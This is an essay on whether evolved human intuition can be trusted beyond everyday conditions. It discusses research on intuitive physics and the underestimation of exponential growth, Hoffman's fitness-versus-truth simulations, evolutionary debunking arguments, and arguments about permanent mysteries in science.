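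A stone dropped a few metres through air lands before it gets near its steady speed. If two balls ten centimetres across, one weighing a kilogram and the other four, are dropped together from ten metres, the heavier one lands only about four thousandths of a second earlier. So the intuition that heavy things fall faster correctly predicts which ball lands first but greatly overestimates its lead.

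Rovelli's argument is a poor defence of ordinary intuition, because he thinks Aristotle's physics is counterintuitive. He credits its accuracy to good observation, and asks anyone who finds it self-evident whether they could have come up with it. Air resistance doesn't explain the other mistakes either. It slows a thrown ball from the moment of release, so it can't be why people think the ball speeds up, and it wouldn't make a ball keep turning after it leaves a curved tube. Hecht and Bertamini also consider their findings at odds with the claim that people's intuitive physics is Aristotle's.

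### Growth that multiplies

Exponential growth is a common example of something intuition can't handle. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as when cases of a disease double every three days. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue such series. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

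*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, illustrates the task with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 22,026 in 1980, which many readers will find hard to believe.

In Wagenaar and Sagaria's simple model, when a series grows as y = e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x is the number of years, people continue it as if it were y = (αe^(βb))^x. Here β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is an adjustment that doesn't depend on the growth rate. Both equal 1 for someone who answers correctly. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person who starts from 148 in 1975 would predict about 400 for 1980, which is too low by a factor of 55.

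The correct answer assumes that the growth continues. Real growth always slows eventually, so someone who guesses low may reasonably be assuming a slowdown. That probably doesn't explain errors this large over five years, but it makes them harder to interpret.

It is also doubtful whether these tasks lie outside the mesocosm. Other experiments found the same error with duckweed spreading over a pond, which anyone can watch. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, well within a human lifetime. People struggle here with exponential growth, which can occur at any size. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene had 521 people extend straight-line and exponential trends. Participants extended the straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated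 exponential growth when the data were noisy.

Timmers and Wagenaar found that the error shrank when the series fell instead of rising. They gave 35 students 30 seconds for each falling series and told them to use intuition instead of formal mathematics. In the group that predicted the value for 1980, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students were roughly right. The series above, if reversed, starts at 22,026, falls to 403 after four years and should reach 3 after another five. A typical student in the experiment would have predicted about 10, which is too high by a factor of about four, whereas the prediction for the rising series was too low by a factor of 55.

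The falling series started near 1,000, 25,000 or 625,000, and the starting size had no systematic effect on α or β. If large numbers were the problem, the errors should have grown with the starting size. Timmers and Wagenaar think rising series are too hard because the answer lies far above every number on the page, whereas in a falling series it has to lie between the last number and zero. They compare the rising task to measuring people's strength with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which nobody can lift.

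### Doubling every three days

During the pandemic, psychologists could study how people judged exponential growth that mattered to them. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In one study, participants guessed the number of cases in the United States on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. Some of the underestimate may have come from ignorance of the figures, since someone with only a vague idea of the total would tend to give similar numbers for every day.

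Another of the studies avoids that problem. All participants were told the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later. The correct answer was the current figure doubled five times. Half of the participants first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than the others'. The steps split up the calculation without giving them any extra facts about the virus. This group was also more willing to support social distancing.

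Wording can matter as much as steps. In an epidemic experiment from *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group read the daily growth rate and another read the doubling time, with between 111 and 116 people answering each question:

| What participants read | Share of biased answers | Median estimate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
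| Grows 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

A disease that grows by 26 per cent a day doubles roughly every three days, so both groups were judging almost the same epidemic. Yet the median estimate was 17 times higher in the group that read the doubling time. Repeatedly multiplying by 1.26 in one's head is nearly impossible, but a patient person can double a number ten times.

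### Large numbers and deep time

Very large numbers and geological time are more likely to lie outside the mesocosm, since nobody can see a billion of anything or live through an ice age. To study how people understand numbers, psychologists often ask them to mark a number's place on a line from, say, zero to 1,000. Chesney and Matthews (2013) point out that a person must first turn the written number into a sense of its magnitude, and then turn that magnitude into a distance. Someone who is unsure how big a written number is may put it in the wrong place even if their sense of magnitude is fine.

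Judgements about deep time have the same ambiguity. On a one-metre line representing the Earth's 4.5 billion years, the roughly 300,000 years of our species take up less than a tenth of a millimetre. A student who gives them a centimetre might have no feel for long durations, might never have learned the dates, or might be unsure how many millions make a billion.

### Inherited fit, learning or a hard task

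People might judge middle-sized things well because they evolved to, because they grew up among such things, or because the questions happen to be easy. The effects of evolution and upbringing are especially hard to separate, since children today grow up among much the same sorts of objects as our ancestors.

Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the curved-tube problem to children between 4 and 12 and to college students. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-aged children made more mistakes. If the belief in curved paths were inherited, we might expect the youngest children to hold it, though inherited traits can also appear late, as adult teeth do. The results fit more easily with the idea that children learn the mistake from experience and some later lose it.

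People who expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a spiral may have learned this from something they really saw. *Grounding Naïve Physics* (2014) argues that many such errors come from applying what people correctly perceive in some conditions to the wrong ones. In an Arizona State University thesis, Dye explores the hypothesis that people expect the curved path because they have watched living things. A person who walks out of a spiral maze does keep curving, unlike a ball. The hypothesis doesn't settle whether the expectation is inherited, because people could learn it in childhood, but they could equally inherit it from ancestors who needed to know where an animal would run next.

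There is strong evidence that people misjudge growth because the task is hard, since reversing the series or breaking the problem into steps reduces the error without changing the scale. Experience probably matters too. Lammers and colleagues cite a study in which living through hyperinflation in Israel in the early 1980s seemed to make people more receptive to information that corrects the bias. In their own data, conservatives underestimated the growth of the virus more than liberals did, which a limit that everyone inherits would not explain.

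Part of the bias remains for inherited fit to explain. Lammers and colleagues also report that earlier researchers found the bias in people with mathematical training and in people with money at stake. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes arithmetical problems, which a pocket calculator could fix, from conceptual ones, which it could not. Participants in that experiment strongly overestimated their accuracy, so many would have had no reason to use a calculator. But the conceptual problems include being overwhelmed by a complex task as well as misunderstanding growth, and either could affect someone with no inherited limit.

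### Where intuition gives out

People's accuracy declined gradually in the growth experiments, without the sudden drop we would expect if the mesocosm had a sharp edge. People who read a growth rate were biased more often about the faster epidemic than about the slower one. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, the 122 participants underestimated growth most when the epidemic was further advanced and the graph had an ordinary linear scale.

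Timmers and Wagenaar found a similar gradient in a second experiment. They gave 27 students 72 graphs, each showing the early parts of two curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. One curve started fast and levelled off, while the other started slowly and steepened. In 67 per cent of their answers, students said the curve that levelled off would arrive first. This preference was absent at the lowest growth rates, moderate at the middle ones and large at the highest.

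The mistakes about balls happen in the middle of the range, so no such gradient can explain them. The balls were neither too small to see nor too fast to follow, yet many people still got the tube or the throw wrong. An object's ordinary size is therefore a weak reason to trust a person's judgement about it. It is more useful to know whether the person has watched many similar events and how much they would have to work out in their head.

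## Does an intuition's evolutionary origin tell us when to trust it?

Someone who wants to use the mesocosm thesis against a particular intuition has to argue roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped a faculty through its effects in a certain range of conditions, R.
2. The case at hand lies outside R.
3. So the faculty's evolutionary history gives no reason to expect it to be right about this case.

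The inference is fairly safe because, by the detector inequality, selection can't favour correct responses to differences that never affected anyone's offspring. But the conclusion removes only one reason for trusting the faculty, and a person may have others, such as long practice with similar cases. Concluding that the intuition provides no evidence also requires the premise that nothing else supports the faculty here, which is easy to overlook and usually hard to defend.

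### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting evidence, which removes the support for a belief without indicating that the belief is false, from rebutting evidence, which indicates that it is false. Suppose something looks red, and then we learn that a red lamp is shining on it. This undercuts our belief that the object is red, because a white object would look red under that lamp too, but the object may still be red. If it looks white in daylight, that rebuts the belief.

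The inference from R can only undercut an intuition, removing support for it without showing that it is false. Dropping two stones from a tower can show that the heavier one doesn't land well before the lighter one, but no fact about our ancestors could. The inference also undercuts opposing intuitions equally. If one person finds it obvious that time had a beginning and another finds it obvious that it didn't, the evolution of our sense of time takes the same support away from both, so neither can treat the other's loss of support as evidence for their own view.

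In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths take a more general form of argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane. In this argument, a belief is unjustified if the process that explains why a person holds it is "off-track", meaning that the process produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true. The mesocosm inference has a weaker conclusion, which is that although the faculty may be on track inside R, evolution gives us no reason to think it stays on track outside.

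### Plantinga's tiger

A faculty may not be reliable even inside R, if an argument that the philosopher Alvin Plantinga made in the early 1990s is right. He argued that naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, defeats itself when combined with evolution. Selection acts directly on behaviour but not on beliefs, so if naturalism and evolution are both true, he argued, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has lost their reason to trust their faculties, and so their reason to accept anything those faculties produce, including naturalism and evolution. Plantinga himself thought that human faculties are mostly reliable because God made them so.

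He illustrated how different beliefs can produce the same behaviour with Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a tiger and needs to run. Paul may run because he believes the tiger will eat him. But he would also run if he thought it was a big friendly cat, wanted to pet it, and believed that the best way to pet a tiger is to run away from it.

The example works for only one meeting with the tiger. If Paul has a general belief that running away is how to pet things, he will also run from his dog when he wants to pet it. Plantinga could give him a different strange desire for each occasion, but then Paul's desire and belief would have to match by luck every time. A true belief about where the tiger is would help Paul whether he wanted to flee it, hunt it or warn his sister. This reply makes wholesale error unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

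Plantinga's argument wouldn't support the mesocosm thesis even if it succeeded. It applies equally to beliefs about tables and beliefs about electrons, so it gives no reason to trust intuition more about one than about the other.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Simulations led the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman to a related doubt. In his "interface theory", perception is like a computer desktop, where a blue icon in the corner lets someone open a file even though the file itself is neither blue nor in the corner.

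In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) made simulated agents compete for three territories. In the simplest version, each territory holds between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" agent sees the exact amounts. A "simple" agent sees green if the amount is above a threshold and red if it isn't, and picks a green territory if there is one. Seeing the exact amounts uses up some of the truth agent's energy and takes time, so the simple agent chooses first when the two meet.

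The simple agent does best with its threshold at 100/√3, or about 58, which gives it an average of about 70 units when it chooses first. A random choice would give 50.5. The truth agent, which knows every amount, would average about 75.5 if it chose first, less than six units more than the simple agent. If the extra knowledge takes more time and energy than those units provide, the truth agent does worse overall.

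This shows that crude perception can beat precise perception, but it doesn't show that false perception can beat true perception, since green territories really do hold more food than red ones. The results are more disturbing when the payoff rises and then falls. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilds Hoffman's model with bananas, whose colour runs from green through yellow to black and whose food value peaks at yellow. The agent has only four signals for the whole scale and always picks the banana with the highest signal. A "truth-preserving" agent must use its signals in the order of the colours, so it prefers black bananas to yellow ones, and its best possible average payoff is 0.48. An "interface" agent can give its top signal to yellow and a low one to both green and black, and it averages 0.67.

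Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned the idea into a theorem. Both of their competitors have the same senses. The Truth strategy works out the most probable cause of each sensation, and picks the sensation whose most probable cause has the higher payoff. The Fitness-only strategy averages the payoff over every possible cause, weighted by its probability. In their example an animal chooses between two sensations, and three foods could be causing them:

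| Food | How common | Chance of causing sensation 1 | Chance of causing sensation 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Sensation 1 most likely comes from B and sensation 2 from C. The Truth strategy compares B's payoff of 4 with C's payoff of 3 and picks sensation 1. But given sensation 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so the average payoff is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5. Given sensation 2, the probabilities are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15, so the average payoff is (60 + 12 + 27)/15 = 6.6. The Fitness-only strategy compares these averages, so it picks sensation 2 and gets the higher average payoff.

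According to the theorem, if an organism has n possible sensations, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), taken over all possible payoffs and all prior probabilities of the states of the world. This minimum is one third with four sensations and 98 per cent with a hundred.

The proof derives this figure by treating every pairing of the sensations the two strategies favour as equally likely. That would make sense if payoffs were scattered at random, and Prakash and colleagues do allow payoffs to vary arbitrarily. In nature, though, a slightly riper banana usually has only a slightly different food value. Martínez quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who calls it unwarranted to assume that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world.

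The losing strategy, "Truth", is also less accurate than its name suggests. An animal that takes sensation 2 to mean "probably C, but possibly A" has a more accurate view of its situation than one that assumes C and ignores the other possibilities. Fitness-only wins in the table because it uses the correct probabilities of all three foods, which are facts about the world. Prakash and colleagues say they put both strategies in this framework only to compare them, and that they think it is a mistake to treat perception as inference about an objective world at all. But the theorem compares two ways of making that inference, so it is hard to see how it could show that perception does something else.

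### Animals with more than one thing to do

Hoffman's model gives the animal one goal and one source of information. Martínez changes this with an example based on bark beetles, some of which choose a host tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his version, a weak smell is best if the bark is dark and a strong smell is best if it is light. The part of the beetle that handles smell has no information about the colour. If it signals how good the smell is for one kind of tree, or a compromise between the two, the beetle's average score is at most 0.44. If it signals how strong the smell is, the rest of the beetle can combine that with the colour, and the average rises to 0.66. This truthful signal gives the higher score once the two ideal smell strengths are more than about 0.15 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

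*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to goals. It imagines a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools. If the frog has no other use for pools, its perception only needs to distinguish good pools from bad ones, and can lump together those that are too fresh and too salty. But if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to know which of the bad pools are fresh. Similarly, a stick looks the same to people whether they want it as firewood or as a weapon. When Berke and colleagues simulated evolution, the difference between the fittest perception and accurate perception disappeared as they added independent goals.

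Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical account of why. Suppose an animal perceives two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, as the same. Let f(w) be the value of state w for a given task. What the animal loses by confusing the two depends on

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average, over all its tasks, of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

weighted by how common the states are and how much each task matters. If even one task that matters gives the two states different values, confusing them has a cost. If no task does, the animal can confuse them for free. With a single task, this yields Hoffman's result. With many, selection favours whatever distinctions the tasks require, so far as the animal has the capacity to make them.

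This is close to a mathematical form of the mesocosm thesis. The value of σ² is zero for two arrangements of atoms in the same sound branch. Real animals may fall short of the optimum, and the model assumes that perception stays fixed while goals change. Still, the replies to Hoffman give a decent reason to trust human perception of middle-sized things, since humans have an unusual number of uses for them. The replies don't justify trusting everything people believe about such things, as the mistakes about thrown balls show.

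### The Milvian bridge

Animals may need true beliefs about some subjects but not others. Wilkins and Griffiths call any argument that links true belief to practical success a "Milvian bridge". The name comes from a battle outside Rome in 312, which tradition says Constantine won because his Christian beliefs were true. In the evolutionary case, the bridge links the facts to the success of those who believe them, making it reasonable to act on beliefs from our evolved faculties.

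Wilkins and Griffiths think it is confused to ask whether selection favours truth or fitness. Some frogs signal by waving a leg, and biologists can sensibly ask whether the habit evolved because it is quiet or because a noisy stream can't drown it out. But it makes no sense to ask whether it evolved because of the stream or because of fitness, since getting a signal past the noise is how the frog gains fitness. They argue that having true beliefs is likewise a way of gaining fitness. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so it must be doing something valuable, and they can't see what that would be if not tracking truth. They still expect mistakes, because accuracy takes resources, and so organisms should get "as much relevant truth as they can afford".

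Common sense passes this test easily. If someone believes that there is a river ahead, the belief usually helps because there is one. Scientific beliefs lack this direct link, since our ancestors' reproduction didn't depend on being right about quantum superpositions. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that for science the link is indirect, because scientists justify their methods and results with data and arguments that ordinary judgement can check.

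An evolutionary origin gives us less reason to trust moral intuitions. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Evolutionary accounts explain why the moral sense helped our ancestors without assuming that it detected objective moral facts. This undercuts moral beliefs if they are about such facts, but not if moral judgements do something else, such as express commitment to a norm.

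Wilkins and Griffiths consider religion the most exposed to debunking. One theory says that people see hidden agents behind events because it was safer for their ancestors to suspect an agent too often than too rarely. Another says that costly religious commitment shows other members of a group that a person is loyal. Both theories could be true even if no god existed, and few believers would accept that their religion makes no factual claims. Wilkins and Griffiths add that "debunking is not disproving", so independent reasons for belief keep whatever force they had.

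The philosopher Helen De Cruz, in *Is the spell broken?*, doesn't see why such arguments, if they work against religion, wouldn't work against every kind of belief, including the belief that other people have minds. The bridge is an answer to this, because the existence of rivers is part of the explanation of why people believe in rivers. But each verdict then depends on the explanation being right and complete. A theist who thinks that God arranged for people to detect him will reject the explanation of religious belief that Wilkins and Griffiths rely on.

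The bridge also implies that scale alone can't define the range R. A theft by a neighbour involves middle-sized things moving at walking pace, yet on this account there may be no evolutionary reason to trust our judgement that it was objectively wrong. R therefore has to be the set of conditions in which being right made a difference.

### Intuitions in philosophy

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross apply an argument much like the mesocosm inference to metaphysics, the study of what fundamentally exists. They see no evolutionary reason to expect people to have good intuitions about the ultimate structure of things. They object in particular to the picture of a world made of little things that bump into each other, which they think philosophers have taken from everyday objects and which current physics doesn't support. They want metaphysicians to help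 unify the results of science instead.

Cian Dorr, reviewing the book in 2010, replied that philosophers often write "intuitively" only to mark a premise they aren't going to argue for. If so, the premise should be judged by what it explains, and the origin of the writer's feeling about it hardly matters. That is a fair defence of some metaphysics, but it doesn't help when the feeling is the only support for the premise.

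In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that philosophers should suspend judgement about most of the imagined cases they use to test theories, such as whether it is permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. He collects experiments in which judgements about such cases vary with people's culture, or with the order and wording of the cases. He thinks this is partly because the cases are unusual and separate things that normally go together. In ordinary life, for instance, shoving a man to his death doesn't save anyone.

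Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that when people judge an imagined case, they use the same ability as when they consider what would have happened if they had missed the bus. On his view, there is no special faculty of philosophical intuition to distrust. In one everyday case, someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and we judge that she doesn't know what time it is. In 2017, Machery and several colleagues reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States mostly agreed about cases of this type. Their agreement removes one reason to doubt these judgments, though it doesn't prove them right.

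An advantage of Machery's limit over the one Ladyman and Ross propose is that new experiments can revise it, because he bases it on how people make judgements now. Their limit depends on the conditions in which humans evolved during the Pleistocene, which no experiment can recreate.

### Correcting common sense with common sense

Using evolutionary biology to limit common sense seems circular, because biologists find fossils with their eyes and compare them using ordinary judgement. If common sense is unreliable, so is the biology, and if it is reliable, there is apparently nothing to limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older tradition in which any appeal to science in the theory of knowledge begs the question. After Darwin, John Dewey and other pragmatists explored the alternative of treating knowing as a natural activity that the sciences can study like any other.

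Vollmer responded to the charge of circularity in a 1987 chapter, *On Supposed Circularities in an Empirically Oriented Epistemology*. As a hypothetical realist, he treats both common sense and evolutionary theory as conjectures. He isn't trying to prove from nothing that human knowledge is reliable, which would make the circle vicious. Science starts from common sense and corrects parts of it, and the corrected picture then has to explain how our common sense was good enough to lead us to it. That explanation could have failed, so the circle serves as a test of consistency.

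Measuring with a ruler is a small-scale example of the same thing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and a ruler shows that they are equal. Reading a ruler also takes eyesight, but people are good at seeing whether a line's end meets a mark, and a strip of paper cut to length gives the same answer. So people can use their vision to find a fault in it, even though the lines go on looking unequal. Wilkins and Griffiths say that we can use our faculties "to debug themselves". Vlerick, in *How can Human Beings Transgress their Biologically Based Views?*, likewise starts from the fact that people do contradict the common-sense theories their biology inclines them toward.

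None of this will satisfy a sceptic who wants a proof that doesn't rely on any human faculty. This also means that the mesocosm's limit is a conjecture. If people's intuitions about some region supposedly beyond the limit kept turning out right, Vollmer would have to move it rather than use it to dismiss the successes.

### Inside or outside?

Premise 2 of the inference is that a case lies outside R, and whether it does depends on how we describe R. Martínez mentions a well-known dispute about the frog's eye. The scientists who first studied it in detail said that certain cells detect "accessible bugs", while the philosopher Ruth Millikan would say that they detect "frog food". Suppose an experimenter rolls a small dark pellet past the frog, which snaps at it however we describe R. The pellet is inside R if R is small dark moving things, but outside if R is food.

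Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any single judgement belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, and nothing about the judgement determines which type counts. People can therefore dismiss an intuition by describing R narrowly, or keep it by describing R broadly.

A person deciding whether to cross a road has to judge when an approaching car will reach them. The car is a solid, medium-sized object, and people have always had to make this judgement about such objects. But it is moving at 30 metres a second, and no ancestor had to dodge anything so large moving so fast. Is the judgement inside R?

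A car s metres wide, d metres away and approaching at v metres a second fills a visual angle of about s/d, which grows at the rate sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time until the car arrives. The psychologist David Lee pointed out in 1976 that a viewer could therefore use this cue to judge when something will arrive without knowing its size or speed. That favours the broad description, since the rule holds for a car as well as for a charging buffalo.

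But the cue works only if the person can see the image growing. A car T seconds away is at a distance of vT metres, so its image grows at the rate s/(vT²), which is lower for faster cars. Six seconds before it arrives, a car doing 30 metres a second is 180 metres away, and its image is growing at a sixth of the rate it would at 5 metres a second. The car may look as if it is hardly moving, and the cue, though still correct, is too faint to use.

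To get the right answer, we had to know what the faculty responds to, whether that cue is still a reliable sign of the truth in the new case, and whether a person can still detect it. The descriptions "middle-sized object" and "unprecedented speed" would not have given us that answer. The frog's pellet fails the second test, because small dark moving things are usually food outside the laboratory, but the pellet isn't. Hardly anyone knows the cues behind most intuitions, so choosing a description is partly guesswork. A person can at least choose it before seeing which verdict follows from it.

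### Origin and track record

When the range is hard to describe, it may be easier to ask how well a person's intuitions have done. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had both studied judgement for decades, Kahneman by documenting its errors and Klein by observing firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they tried to work out why their opinions of intuition differed so much, and found that they largely agreed. A trained intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

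Chess and much of firefighting meet both conditions. Picking stocks and forecasting politics years ahead do not, because the cues are poor and the results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other events. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can feel just as confident when the conditions are not met, so a person's confidence is no substitute for checking them.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease and making his own predictions come true. A good record is therefore evidence of a good intuition only if the person's own actions didn't produce it.

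Natural selection can be seen as very slow training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as both generating and maintaining the reliability of our senses. But its feedback consisted of births and deaths, which is far less detailed than the correction a chess player gets in an afternoon.

When an intuition's track record conflicts with what its evolutionary origin would suggest, we should go by the track record. No ancestor played chess, so evolution gives us no specific reason to trust a grandmaster's sense that a position is lost, yet she is usually right. Many people wrongly predict how the ball in the curved tube will move, even though its size and speed would have been familiar to our ancestors. Evolutionary origin matters most when there is no track record, and even then it supplies only a starting expectation that a few good tests could overturn.

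Some judgements have had neither natural selection nor feedback to make them accurate. Suppose an engineer feels strongly that a buried store of nuclear waste will stay dry for 10,000 years. Selection never rewarded anyone for being right over such a period, and she will never find out whether she was right. Her feeling is therefore almost no evidence about the store. The store may still stay dry, and she can look for evidence in rock formations that have already kept water out for longer.

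## How do people come to know what they cannot picture?

Physicists know a great deal about electrons and curved space-time, although being right about either never helped our ancestors leave more offspring. Vollmer's explanation is that intuition is limited to the mesocosm, but people can extend their knowledge beyond it with language, mathematics, instruments and testing. They can describe an idea they cannot picture and use mathematics to work out what follows from it. Instruments turn events that are too small, fast or distant to perceive into something a person can see or hear, such as a number on a screen. People can then test the idea and drop it if it fails.

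Mathematics lets people work out the properties of objects they cannot picture. Hardly anyone would claim to visualise a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but anyone can count its corners using coordinates. Each corner of a cube has three coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so a cube has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. Each corner of a tesseract has four, so a tesseract has 16 corners. Moving along an edge changes one coordinate, so four edges meet at each corner, and since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. On a square face, two coordinates vary and the other two stay fixed. There are 6 ways to choose the pair that varies and 4 ways to fix the others, which makes 24 faces. The same reasoning gives a cube 12 edges and 6 faces, which readers can check on a die.

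People seem to build this mathematics out of modest inherited abilities. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) cites infant researcher Elizabeth Spelke's view that humans are born with two number senses. One is exact but stops at about three. The other compares larger quantities roughly, so people can tell 50 things from 25 at a glance but not 31 from 30. Counting combines the exactness of the first with the range of the second. Counting doesn't develop automatically, since each culture has to invent or borrow a number system.

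Instruments also build on abilities people already have. Anyone can see the Sun, and a simple telescope can show Jupiter's moons. Detecting the faint radiation left over from the big bang takes sensitive radio equipment and a theory that explains what the signal is. Vlerick argues that our senses put no absolute limit on what we can detect, because everything physical affects other things, and those effects should eventually leave a trace that some instrument can pick up. That holds only in principle, because space is expanding, for instance, and light that the most distant galaxies are emitting now will never reach us.

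### The case for permanent mysteries

Several thinkers believe that this progress must end somewhere. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) calls them "new mysterians". The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. He argues that people do science with a "science-forming faculty", which has limits because it is part of our biology, and he considers this a truism. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection wouldn't have produced brainpower that our ancestors had no use for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks, without relying on evolution, that any finite mind has a structure of its own, which rules out some thoughts.

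Colin McGinn, another philosopher, has worked out the idea in most detail. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. His main example is how the brain gives rise to consciousness, which he believes has a natural explanation that humans will never find. In his view, we understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. This works for a clock or a molecule, but he argues that it can't capture how conscious states arise from the brain.

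McGinn needs a much stronger premise than the mesocosm thesis. The thesis removes one reason for trusting intuition about consciousness, but McGinn has to show that nothing else could replace intuition.

### Having a theory and grasping it

Boudry and colleagues reply that the mysterians conflate two different failures. People lack what Boudry and colleagues call representational access when they cannot form an accurate theory of some part of the world. They lack imaginative understanding when they have the theory but cannot make intuitive sense of it. Mathematicians have representational access to the tesseract, whether or not any of them can imagine it.

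Satellite navigation has to correct for the effects of relativity on clocks. Without a correction, clocks on GPS satellites would gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, mostly because gravity is weaker in orbit. A radio signal travels more than 11 kilometres in that time. Engineers can use the equations of relativity to make the correction without picturing curved space-time.

McGinn says that the correct theory of consciousness is out of reach, but much of his evidence is that thinking about the subject bewilders us. The quantum world bewilders physicists too, and they have an extremely accurate theory of it. If McGinn counts the quantum world as closed to us, then we can do excellent science on a subject that is closed to us. If he doesn't, our bewilderment is weak evidence that consciousness is closed to us.

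This doesn't affect McGinn's argument about parts and laws. Boudry and colleagues call that argument speculative and say it has little to do with current cognitive science. They also find it paradoxical, because McGinn has to know a lot about consciousness to be sure that our minds can't explain it. He could fairly answer that a person can know a method is too limited to explain something without already having the explanation. But then he has to show that people can't develop a better method.

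### Brains with tools

The analogy with other animals compares their unaided brains with ours, but people rarely do science with an unaided brain. In *The end of science*, Riegler (1998) collects examples of how little the unaided brain can hold. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 and ten take 1,023. According to Riegler, people without pencil and paper fail with more than three discs. The discs and pegs are well inside the mesocosm, but the list of moves is too long for short-term memory.

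A better description can sometimes make a long search unnecessary. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover them. Nobody can picture all the possible arrangements. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The two missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them.

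Where there is no such shortcut, Riegler recommends handing the deductions to a computer. He describes an experiment by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which 48 people each spent 120 simulated months as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. They tended to neglect side effects and long-term consequences, and many picked one central variable and reasoned outwards from it. A computer can keep track of all the variables at once, but someone still has to decide which ones to include and may neglect the same things.

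People can also know more by relying on each other. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community as a whole does. A physicist who says she knows the particle exists is partly depending on colleagues whose work she couldn't check herself.

Riegler concludes that science is a way of organising experience so that people can make predictions, not a way of knowing the universe. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld: many different keys can open the same lock, so we learn little about the inside of a lock from a key that opens it. Vollmer's hypothetical realism is the stronger claim that theories can capture some of the world's real structure. In its favour, theories sometimes correctly predict kinds of events that nobody had in mind when proposing them. That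 would be surprising if theories had no more in common with the world than a lucky key has with a lock. The mesocosm thesis doesn't settle this old dispute, but on either view, a theory can predict well without anyone being able to picture what it describes.

### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and colleagues think that each step of inquiry will probably take more effort than the last, but that no particular step will be impossible. Max Planck, who helped found quantum theory, similarly complained that every advance in science makes the next task harder. Mysterians usually write instead as if inquiry would one day have to stop.

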